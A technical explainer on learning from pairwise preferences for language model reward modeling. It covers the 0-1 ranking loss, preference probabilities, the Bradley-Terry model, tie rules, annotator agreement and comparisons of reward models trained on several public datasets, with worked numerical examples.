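# Learning from pairwise preferences in language models: scoring functions, preference distributions and the 0-1 ranking loss

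## Prompts, response pairs, labels and the 0-1 ranking loss

Preference learning trains language models on comparisons. A person or another AI model reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better response. A learning algorithm uses thousands of these picks to fit a function that gives better responses higher scores. Developers use the method for qualities that no program can check, such as the pacing of a story or the clarity of an explanation. They collect comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

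Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate network, the reward model, to output a score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they compute a score from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. The same formal setup covers both methods. As stated in *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026), it consists of a distribution over prompts, pairs of responses and labels; a function that scores each response; the difference between the two scores; and a loss that equals 1 when the sign of the difference disagrees with the label.

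### From a dataset record to a label

NVIDIA's page for *HelpSteer 3*, a dataset of 40,476 human comparisons, shows some records in full. One prompt asks for a JavaScript program that reverses the order of the words in a line of text, reverses the letters in each word, then inserts the word's first letter between each pair of letters. Response 1 attempts all the steps, but response 2 leaves out the last one (its code takes each word apart and puts it back together unchanged). Three annotators scored the pair −1, −3 and −2 on a scale from −3 to 3, where a negative number favors response 1. The overall preference is the average of their scores, −2.

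In the formal setup, a preference dataset is a collection of records (x, y, y', w), where x is the prompt, y is response 1, y' is response 2 and w is the label. The label is +1 if the annotators preferred the first response, as they did here, and −1 if they preferred the second. NVIDIA's scores use the opposite sign, which is easy to get wrong when loading the data. The conversion also discards the strength of the preference, since scores of −1 and −3 both become w = +1.

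Many training libraries use a different layout. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used open-source library, describes records with a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. There is no label field, because the field names already show which response was preferred. If y is the chosen response and y' is the rejected one, w is always +1.

The label −2 combines several people's scores. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to judge each pair independently. They kept the three scores that agreed most closely, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. The JavaScript record's scores range from −1 to −3, exactly two points apart, so they kept it.

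Some averages round to 0, such as that of the scores +1, −1 and +1, although no annotator could call the pair a tie. The setup has no label for a tie, and Wang and colleagues leave these records out when they train reward models. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a loader for its training software, instead fills both the chosen and the rejected field with response 1 and logs a warning. Two copies of one response always have the same score, so such a record carries no information about which responses people like.

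### The comparison distribution and the preference probability

The distribution behind a preference dataset has two factors. The comparison distribution is how often each prompt and pair of responses turns up, whatever the label. The preference probability is the chance that y wins when an annotator compares it with y' for prompt x:

η(x, y, y') = P(w = +1 | x, y, y')

The probability of a record is the first factor times η if the label is +1, or times 1 − η if it is −1. Suppose a dataset holds 100 comparisons of response A with response B for the same prompt, and A won 80 of them. Then η(A, B) is about 0.8, and the pair's weight in the comparison distribution is 100 divided by the total number of records. For data in the chosen-and-rejected layout, one has to count both orders, as Pukdee and colleagues do, and divide the number of records in which A beat B by the number in which the two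 were compared. Counting only the records with A in the first field would give a preference probability of 1 for every pair, since the winner always comes first.

The people who build a dataset choose its comparison distribution. Wang and colleagues took prompts from real users' conversations with chatbots and answered each with two different models from a pool of 17. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, paired a response that drew on the user's personal memories with one that did not. For each participant, an AI evaluator then picked the 15 of 100 candidate pairs with the largest differences due to memory, so pairs of nearly identical answers will be rare in this dataset. We can infer little about a scoring function's ranking error on one of these datasets from its error on the other.

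*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines η as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers y. A single label is then a Bernoulli variable that equals +1 with probability η, so it is only a noisy estimate of η. The average of m independent labels is an unbiased estimate with variance η(1 − η)/m. At η = 0.8, the standard error is still about 0.13 with ten labels, and few datasets have that many for each pair. Li and colleagues got their labels for each pair from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they told to answer as a different randomly chosen persona each time.

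In practice, η lies further from 0 and 1 the more people disagree, and they disagree often. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets that had previously released only aggregated labels. In MultiPref, which had four annotators for each pair, 39% of pairs had annotators on opposite sides, excluding cases where everyone's preference was slight or tied. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the figure was 24%. The most common cause of disagreement was length. For example, annotators split when one model used 356 words and another 53 to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Errors in a response played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Carelessness explains little of the disagreement, so more careful annotators would not move η to 0 or 1 on most of these pairs.

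The same person's preference can also change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 34 of the 46 preferences they had first rated "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better". The sample is small, but a person who picks A over B with probability 0.8, independently each time, would agree with herself at the same rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

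Another assumption, usually unstated, is that swapping the two responses swaps the probabilities, so that η(x, y', y) = 1 − η(x, y, y'). This fails if annotators favor the response on the left. Wang and colleagues found hardly any such bias in HelpSteer3, where the average preference was −0.003 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.95.

### Scores and the 0-1 ranking loss

A scoring function h(x, y) gives each response to a prompt one number. It can be the output of a reward model, a quantity computed from a language model's probabilities, or simply the length of the response. For a record (x, y, y', w) the score difference is

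Δh = h(x, y) − h(x, y')

and its sign is the predicted preference: positive for y, negative for y'. The 0-1 ranking loss compares this prediction with the label. It is 1 if sign(Δh) differs from w and 0 if the two agree. If the JavaScript responses score 3.1 and 1.4, the difference is +1.7, the label is +1, and the loss is 0. Scores of 3.1 and 3.0 would also give a loss of 0, and scores of 1.4 and 3.1 a loss of 1.

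The ranking error of h is the expected value of this loss over the distribution of records, which is the probability that the predicted preference is wrong on a new record. Accuracy is one minus the ranking error. We estimate both on a finite test set by counting correct and incorrect predictions.

A small example makes the quantities concrete. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C. Annotators compare each of the three pairs equally often, and

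η(A, B) = 0.8, η(B, C) = 0.7, η(A, C) = 0.9.

Take a score that ranks A first, B second and C third. On the pair A and B it predicts A, which is wrong whenever an annotator happens to prefer B, so with probability 0.2. On B and C it is wrong with probability 0.3, and on A and C with probability 0.1. The ranking error is the mean, 0.2. Now let the score put B ahead of A and leave C last. The error on A and B rises to 0.8, nothing else changes, and the mean becomes 0.4. Three responses allow six orders without ties:

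| Order, best first | Error on A and B | Error on B and C | Error on A and C | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| B, C, A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| C, B, A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The table needs no column for the scores because the loss depends only on their order. If g is a strictly increasing function, then h(x, y) is greater than h(x, y') exactly when g(h(x, y)) is greater than g(h(x, y')). Applying g to every score therefore preserves the sign of every difference and the loss on every record. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C have the same ranking error as their cubes, 8, 1 and 0. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis note in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (2008) that any strictly increasing transformation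 of an optimal scoring function is also optimal.

A shift that depends only on the prompt has no effect either. If c(x) is added to the score of every response to prompt x, it cancels:

[h(x, y) + c(x)] − [h(x, y') + c(x)] = h(x, y) − h(x, y')

Both responses in a record answer the same prompt, so ranking error doesn't constrain how scores compare across prompts. For example, a scoring function can give every answer to a coding question 50 points more than any poem and still have the lowest possible error.

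### The lowest possible error

No scoring function in the example gets below 0.2, and the reason is the annotators' disagreement. For a single pair there are only two predictions to choose from. Predicting y is wrong with probability 1 − η, and predicting y' is wrong with probability η. The better choice is the response that more people prefer, and its error is the smaller of the two numbers, min(η, 1 − η). Averaging over the comparison distribution gives the lowest possible error:

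lowest possible error = E[min(η, 1 − η)]

Clémençon and colleagues proved the equivalent statement for ranking in general. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in terms of accuracy: the best attainable accuracy is the mean of max(η, 1 − η), which in the example is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8. This is the best accuracy among all rules that choose a winner separately for each pair. A single scoring function can reach it only if the majority preferences are consistent with one order, as they are here.

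Putting a pair in the wrong order raises its probability of error from the smaller of η and 1 − η to the larger, an increase of |2η − 1|. The ranking error of any score without ties is therefore the lowest possible error plus an average over all pairs, in which each wrongly ordered pair contributes |2η − 1| and each correctly ordered pair contributes zero. The order B, A, C gets only the pair A and B wrong, out of three pairs. The increase for that pair is |2 × 0.8 − 1| = 0.6, which adds 0.6/3 = 0.2 to the minimum of 0.2. Reversing B and C instead would add only 0.4/3. A pair on which people split evenly adds nothing to the minimum in either order.

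This average weights each pair by its probability under the comparison distribution. If 80% of the comparisons were between A and C, and the other two pairs had 10% each, the lowest possible error would fall to 0.13 and the order B, A, C would have an error of 0.19. Misordering A and B would add 0.06 instead of 0.2, because only 10% of the comparisons would be between them.

Combining several people's votes into one label also changes the lowest possible error. Suppose each label in the example were the majority vote of three independent annotators. A would then beat B with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and the other two probabilities would rise to 0.784 and 0.972. The lowest possible error would drop from 0.2 to 0.116, even though people's preferences had not changed. Filtering out contested pairs, as Wang and colleagues did, also lowers it. A reward model with 88% accuracy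 on majority labels and one with 80% on single labels may therefore be equally good.

For real datasets the minimum loss is mostly unknown, since most pairs have only one label or a few. Repeated judgments allow a rough bound. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 72.8% accuracy for its own model on pairs with a strong preference, and participants who judged such pairs twice agreed with themselves 73.9% of the time. Self-agreement can be lower than the best possible accuracy because it compares two noisy labels, while accuracy compares a prediction with one. In the coin-toss example above, a person with 68% self-agreement can be predicted 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, self-agreement of 73.9% implies a best possible accuracy of 74% if all the uncertainty is in evenly balanced pairs, and 85% if it is spread equally over all pairs. The model could therefore be close to the best possible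 accuracy or well below it. The range itself is uncertain because it is based on only 46 repeated judgments from ten people.

### Ties between scores

A score difference of exactly zero favors neither response, and authors handle such ties differently. Mohri and Zhong set sign(0) = 1, which counts every tie as a prediction that the first response wins. The error of a tied score then depends on the order of the responses in each pair. For example, suppose a constant score gives A, B and C the same number. If the data list the pairs as (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C), the more popular response always comes first, and the error is 0.2, the lowest possible. If the data list them as (B, A), (C, B) and (C, A), the error is 0.8.

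Wills and colleagues avoid this by giving half credit for a tie. The constant score then has an error of 0.5 however the pairs are listed, which is the natural value for a function that does not distinguish between responses. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) breaks ties uniformly at random, which gives the same error on average. Randomly shuffling the two responses in every record also gives the constant score an average error of 0.5 under Mohri and Zhong's convention.

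Hugging Face's library uses a third rule for ties. The accuracy it logs during DPO training is the share of records in which the chosen response scores strictly higher than the rejected one, so a tie counts as an error. The three conventions differ most on data in the chosen-and-rejected layout, where the label is always +1. On such data, a constant score has an accuracy of 100% under sign(0) = 1, 50% with half credit and 0% in the library's log.

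Exact ties are rare when a network outputs scores with many decimal places, so the choice of tie rule hardly matters. They are common with whole-number ratings, such as an AI judge's marks from 1 to 5. An accuracy figure for such a judge is hard to interpret unless the tie rule is stated. Half credit is the safest of the three rules because its result does not depend on how the data is laid out.

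### Surrogate losses and the Bradley-Terry model

The goal is to minimize ranking error, but neural networks learn by gradient descent, which cannot minimize it directly. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes when each parameter moves by a tiny amount, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose A, B and C score 1.0, 1.2 and 0, which ranks them B, A, C and gives a ranking error of 0.4. Raising A's score to 1.1 or even 1.19 leaves the error at 0.4. The error drops to 0.2 only when A passes B. The 0-1 ranking loss is a step function of the score difference, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The gradient therefore gives no indication that A's score should rise.

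Practitioners therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the score difference that is large when the difference has the wrong sign and small when it has the right one. The usual choice is the logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(−w·Δh))

With natural logarithms, the logistic loss is 0.69 when the scores are tied. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Its slope is never zero. In the example, where A trails B by 0.2 and 80% of labels favor A, the expected logistic loss on that pair has a slope of −0.35 with respect to h(A) − h(B), so a small step of gradient descent raises A's score relative to B's.

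The logistic loss has a second justification, from statistics. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the preference probability depends on the difference between two of them:

η(x, y, y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. If h plays the part of the hidden score, the model assigns probability σ(Δh) to the label +1 and 1 − σ(Δh) = σ(−Δh) to the label −1. Both cases fit in one expression, σ(w·Δh). Its negative logarithm is

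−log σ(w·Δh) = log(1 + exp(−w·Δh))

which is the logistic loss. Minimizing the average logistic loss over a dataset is the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood.

This has a consequence for what the scores mean. On a single pair, the expected logistic loss is η log(1 + exp(−Δh)) + (1 − η) log(1 + exp(Δh)). Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(Δh) = η, or

Δh = log(η/(1 − η))

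The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. It is positive when η is above one half and negative when it is below, so a predictor that matched it on every pair would also have the lowest possible ranking error, as Wills and colleagues note. But minimizing the logistic loss requires more than the right sign. Any scores in the order A, B, C minimize the ranking error in the example, while the logistic loss for each pair is lowest at a particular gap: 1.39 between A and B, 0.85 between B and C, and 2.20 between A and C. Stretching the scores changes the logistic loss but not the ranking error. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither.

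The first two gaps, 1.39 and 0.85, sum to about 2.23, but the third is 2.20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two probabilities imply that η(A, C) is 28/31, or about 0.903, whereas the example has 0.9. The best-fitting scores split this discrepancy among the pairs and keep the order A, B, C, so the model can be slightly false without causing any ranking errors. Mohri and Zhong argue, however, that when a real network is trained on the logistic loss, a loss close to its minimum need not mean few ranking errors.

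Pairwise preference models and the 0-1 ranking loss are older than language models. Louis Thurstone modeled paired judgments in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in *Biometrika* in 1952. The 0-1 ranking loss comes from learning to rank, a branch of machine learning used for tasks such as ordering search results. Around 2000, Ralf Herbrich, Thorsten Joachims and others adapted the support vector machine, then a leading classification method, to ranking. Clémençon and colleagues, motivated by document retrieval and credit-risk screening, defined ranking risk as the probability of putting two random items in the wrong order, and observed that this makes ranking a problem of classifying pairs. *A review on ranking problems in statistical learning* (2019) calls the same probability the hard ranking risk. In learning to rank, each item usually has its own label, such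 as a document's relevance, and the correct order of a pair follows from the two labels, whereas in a preference dataset only the pair has a label.

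## A reward model trained on four preference datasets

Developers usually make a reward model from an existing language model, which turns text into a list of several thousand numbers, its representation of the text, and computes probabilities for the next word from that list. They replace the word-predicting layer with one that outputs a single number, the score h(x, y). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with a model that could already write summaries and added a linear layer with random initial weights. In symbols,

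h(x, y) = v · φ(x, y) + b

where φ(x, y) is the representation, v is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The constant cancels in the score difference:

Δh = v · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y')]

Developers therefore set b by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

Estimating a separate score for each response without the network, as chess federations do for players, would require far more comparisons than a typical preference dataset contains. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modeling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2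 comparisons, while separate scores require at least on the order of N log N. Separate estimation also couldn't score a response that nobody had compared yet. A reward model computes its score from the representation, so a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of other responses with similar representations.

### One gradient step

Training lowers the logistic loss on the score differences. If the representations stay fixed and only v changes, this is ordinary logistic regression with φ(x, y) − φ(x, y') as the input. For a record in which y is the preferred response, one step of gradient descent with learning rate a changes the weights to

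v + a · (1 − σ(Δh)) · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y')]

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, (3, 2) for y and (2, 0) for y', so the difference is (1, 2). Let the weights be (0.4, −0.3) and b be zero. Then y scores 0.6 and y' scores 0.8, which is the wrong order. The factor 1 − σ(−0.2) is 0.55. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.055 × (1, 2) to the weights, which become (0.455, −0.19). Now y scores 0.985 and y' scores 0.91, which is the right order.

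If y had already led by 4, the factor would have been 0.018, and the same step would have moved the score difference from 4 to 4.009, about thirty times less. So pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently contribute very little to training.

The factor is 0.5 when the scores are tied and rises as the response labeled worse pulls ahead, to 0.98 at a lead of 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a kind of automatic selection of hard examples, but its claim that the gradients are largest on pairs with similar scores is not quite right. A mislabeled record therefore gets almost the largest possible factor when the model correctly scores the better response 4 points higher.

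The size of the step also depends on the distance between the two representations. In the example the score difference changed by 0.1 × 0.55 × 5, where 5 is the squared distance between (3, 2) and (2, 0). If the distance were a tenth as large, the same error would change the score difference by a hundredth as much. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured this effect in full-sized models. They grouped pairs by score difference and found that within each group, the gradient grew with the distance between the representations. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the pairs that test reasoning had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. In these pairs the wrong solution may differ from the right one by a single logical error. Weighting each pair's loss by the inverse of its distance raised performance on the reasoning pairs by over 5% in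 some of their experiments.

### Origins in games and summaries

The method came to language models from simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which they preferred. They fitted a network whose output, summed over a clip, predicted the choice under the Bradley-Terry model, and compared the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability could not exceed 0.95. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on a task. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues used the same loss on 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

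### Four training sets and one test set

To see how much the choice of dataset matters, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them all on the same pairs. They kept the language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, frozen and trained only the final linear layer. The hypothesis set (the scoring functions the reward model can represent) is therefore the set of linear functions of Llama's representation, which is a list of 4,096 numbers.

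Each model learned from 10,000 pairs. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, concentrates on safety. SHP infers preferences from Reddit users' votes on comments, and UltraFeedback contains an AI model's judgments of answers to general instructions. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback. The results are averages over five training runs:

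| Training data | Accuracy | Score separation | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 10.8 | 0.00033 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 10.5 | 0.00009 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 8.8 | 0.00151 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 11.3 | 0.00090 |

The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, as expected, since its training and test pairs come from the same source. The model trained on SHP came second, although SHP's Reddit comments look little like a chatbot's answers. The models trained on the two safety-oriented datasets came last, and the difference between them is about one standard error, too small to rank them.

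Accuracy in this table measures agreement with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Pukdee and colleagues discarded UltraFeedback's own labels for the test pairs and used Skywork to relabel them. An accuracy of 82.2% means that the trained model and Skywork scored the same response higher in 82.2% of pairs. One advantage is that all four models are tested against the same consistent labels. Those labels are also deterministic, so η is 0 or 1 on every pair and the lowest possible error is zero. With human labels the lowest possible error would be well above zero, so these accuracies are not comparable with accuracies on human judgments. Skywork is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, which may make it easier for a layer on top of Llama's representations to agree with it.

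Agreement with a reward model can differ a lot from agreement with people. *DualEval* (2026), a study of methods for evaluating language models, compared two reward models' choices with human choices, leaving out ties. A public model picked the response people preferred in 57% of coding pairs, 60% of general pairs and 71% of math pairs. A proprietary model did so in 74%, 74% and 88% of the same pairs. The public model's 57% on coding is close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the samples were small, from 120 to 376 pairs.

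### Score separation and connectivity

The last two columns of the table come from a theory of when preference learning succeeds. It starts from a target score r*, which the reward model is supposed to learn. If two responses have target scores 2 apart, the model can misjudge the difference by anything less than 2 and still order them correctly. Accuracy should therefore be higher when the target scores are further apart, which score separation measures, and when the model estimates their differences more precisely.

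Connectivity describes how well the training pairs support that estimate. Take two scoring functions f and g from the hypothesis set, and compare how much their score differences disagree on training pairs and on test pairs:

E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²]

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If it is close to zero, there are two functions that nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, and we cannot determine from the training pairs which is right. For example, suppose a representation consists of one number for politeness and one for factual accuracy, which vary independently. In the test pairs, both numbers have a mean squared difference of 1. In the training pairs, the mean squared difference is also 1 for politeness but only 0.01 for accuracy, because annotators mostly compared polite and rude versions of equally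 accurate answers. Connectivity is then 0.01, and the worst case is a pair of functions that differ only in their weight on accuracy. For any linear layer, connectivity can be calculated as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the representation differences in the two sets of pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound. For any positive number k, and with high probability,

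accuracy ≥ P(|Δr*| ≥ k) − D · C/(k² · connectivity)

where D is a constant and C grows with the complexity of the hypothesis set and shrinks with the amount of data. The first term is the share of test pairs whose target scores lie at least k apart. The second limits how many of those pairs the model can get wrong. The bound assumes that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with score r* and that r* is in the hypothesis set.

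They also tested the theory on simulated data with 16 possible responses and a known target score. Spacing the target scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, most when there were few training pairs. When they varied the quality of the losing responses, connectivity fell from a peak of about 4 to 0.03 when the losers were nearly always very bad, and to 0.006 when they were nearly always very good. Accuracy fell too. These connectivity values are on a slightly different scale from those in the table. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, because the ratio describes the worst case and the target may be easier to learn.

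In the table of real datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have large score separation but low connectivity, SHP has high connectivity but small score separation, and UltraFeedback has a good deal of both. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs both. This fits the numbers, but four datasets are very few for testing an explanation with two variables.

The measurements are also hard to interpret. The theory concerns the separation of the target scores, but the table gives the separation of the trained model's scores, which training can inflate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 8.8 means an error probability of about 1 in 7,000, yet these models disagreed with Skywork on 18% to 26% of pairs. This is probably because a layer with 4,096 weights can order nearly all of its 10,000 training pairs correctly, after which scaling up the scores keeps lowering the logistic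 loss. UltraFeedback's measured connectivity is 0.0009, although by definition it should be 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution. Estimation error may explain the gap, since among thousands of dimensions there will always be some in which a limited training sample varies very little by chance.

Connectivity also does not depend on the labels. If the annotators of a safety dataset prefer a refusal where the Skywork label favors a helpful answer, a model trained on their judgments will lose accuracy even if its training pairs cover the test pairs well. The experiment does not distinguish label disagreement from poor coverage as the cause of lower accuracy.

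### What logistic training recovers

The theory above takes the Bradley-Terry model for granted. Pukdee and colleagues also worked out what logistic training finds when no score fits the preferences exactly. On a single pair, the expected logistic loss is the cross-entropy between η and the predicted probability σ(Δh). This equals a term that depends only on η plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

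KL(η, q) = η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)), where q = σ(Δh)

The divergence is zero if the prediction equals η and positive otherwise. For η = 0.8 it is 0.19 at a prediction of 0.5 and 0.83 at a prediction of 0.2. Averaging over the comparison distribution gives

expected logistic loss = constant + E[KL(η, σ(Δh))]

Training therefore searches for the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the hypothesis set contains the right score, the minimizer recovers η exactly.

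If they do not, the closest model can get the order wrong, even when a correct order exists. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 95% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often. The majority preferences give the order A, B, C, which has a ranking error of 0.30. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B first, with predicted probabilities of 0.41, 0.81 and 0.74 for the three pairs and a ranking error of 0.33. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each response's predicted win rate over all its comparisons must equal its actual one. B wins 70% of its comparisons because it almost always beats C, while A wins only 57.5%, so B gets the higher score.

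The comparison distribution can reverse this result without any change in people's preferences. If 80% of the comparisons were between A and B and the other two pairs made up 10% each, the best fit would predict 0.53 for A against B, and A would come first.

In the equal-weight example, the fitted model underestimates A's chance against B, B's against C and C's against A by 0.14 each. These errors form a loop and cancel in each response's overall win rate, so they don't affect the fitted scores. Pukdee and colleagues used such loops to build a test. They started with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, shifted the probabilities around randomly chosen loops of three responses, and trained on samples from both versions.

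The scores approached the same target in both cases. As the training set grew from 128 to 131,072 records, their typical error fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original preferences and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered ones. The average error of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.07 to 0.03 on the original preferences, but only from 0.10 to 0.07 on the altered ones. More data brings the model closer to the best Bradley-Terry fit, but does not bring that fit closer to the true probabilities.

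### Winners and losers from separate sources

Some ways of collecting data guarantee that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Suppose that for each prompt, a developer draws the winner from one distribution, p+, and the loser from another, p−, independently of each other. The developer might use a strong language model for the winners and a weak one for the losers. The probability of a record in which y beats y' is proportional to p+(y) · p−(y'), and for the opposite result it is proportional to p+(y') · p−(y). The odds of y beating y' are the ratio of the two:

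η/(1 − η) = [p+(y)/p−(y)] / [p+(y')/p−(y')]

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a difference between two scores, where the score of a response is log(p+(y)/p−(y)). Suppose A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the winners and 20%, 30% and 50% of the losers. Their scores are log 3, log 1 and log 0.2, or 1.10, 0 and −1.61. The model predicts that A beats B with probability σ(1.10) = 0.75. Counting records gives the same answer, since A beats B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of them and B beats A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, and 18/(18 + 6) = 0.75.

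The score in this design measures how much more often a response appears among the winners than among the losers, which need not be the same as quality. If the strong model uses bulleted lists more often than the weak one, lists will raise the score whether or not they improve an answer.

Independence fails when someone produces the winner by editing the loser, for instance by correcting a mistake in it. Each winner then depends on one particular loser, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit such data. Preferences can still follow the model without independent draws. But if the edited version always wins, η is 1, which no finite score difference can produce. The comparisons also split into isolated pairs, and only the shared representation connects the scores of one pair to those of another.

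### Scores that only get the order right

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry model. A common use of a reward model is to sample many responses and keep the one with the highest score. This depends only on the order of the scores, so the predicted probabilities don't need to be accurate. Sun and colleagues call getting the order right "order consistency", which is the same goal as minimizing ranking error. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, subtracted a penalty from the score for straying from the original model, and stretching the scores changes how much that penalty matters.

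Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model agrees closely with noisy labels, it must mostly agree with the true order, provided that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true scores are further apart. The result holds only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels, which is often impossible when the labels come from humans.

Their alternative to Bradley-Terry training ignores which responses were paired. They train an ordinary classifier to separate all the winners from all the losers, and use its log-odds as the score. With equal numbers of winners and losers, the ideal classifier's log-odds are log(p+(y)/p−(y)), which equals the Bradley-Terry score when winners and losers are drawn independently. The two methods should differ mainly when the draws are not independent. For example, a good response that annotators compared only with better ones would get a low score from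 the classifier, whereas the Bradley-Terry model accounts for the quality of the responses it lost to.

Their experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and two Anthropic datasets. They labelled the data with existing reward models in place of annotators, and added noise that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. To test each trained model, they sampled 500 responses per prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and scored that response with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The Bradley-Terry models did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. Above that level, the classifiers lost less performance and did better.

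The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(β · Δr), where Δr is the difference between the true scores and β controls the noise. These preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it is surprising that the classifiers did better on noisy data. Their advantage must come from how well each method learns from a limited number of noisy labels. The simulation doesn't show whether the result carries over to people, whose disagreements are less regular.

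Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which the usual setup does not allow. This improved the reward models, especially when the responses to any one prompt were of similar quality. The simulated annotators were scoring functions, so they could make such comparisons easily. It is much less clear how a person would decide whether a poem is better than an answer to a coding question.

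### How far annotators agree

Noise levels of 5% to 38% are realistic for human data. Stiennon and colleagues kept in close contact with their annotators, gave them regular feedback and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. They agreed on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Each figure has a sampling error of only a few points, and there is no sign that the annotators were less consistent than the researchers, who had written the instructions.

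*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats agreement between annotators as the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The best model reached 65.7% accuracy on held-out pairs, and the paper attributes most of the model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs rather than to its limitations.

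That conclusion does not follow, because agreement between two people can be lower than the best possible accuracy, as self-agreement can be in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. By the same arithmetic, if the agreement rate is 71.4%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 71.4% to 83%, which would put the model between 6 and 17 points below it. If the labels are majority votes of the three experts, the ceiling could be as high as 92%.

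Agreement also depends on which pairs annotators see and what instructions they get. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 for two people who compared records of AI agents carrying out tasks, using detailed criteria for each type of task. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and if annotators favor each side equally often, these values correspond to raw agreement of about 86% to 93%. But the two people saw only pairs that AI judges had already compared twice, by different methods, with consistent results.

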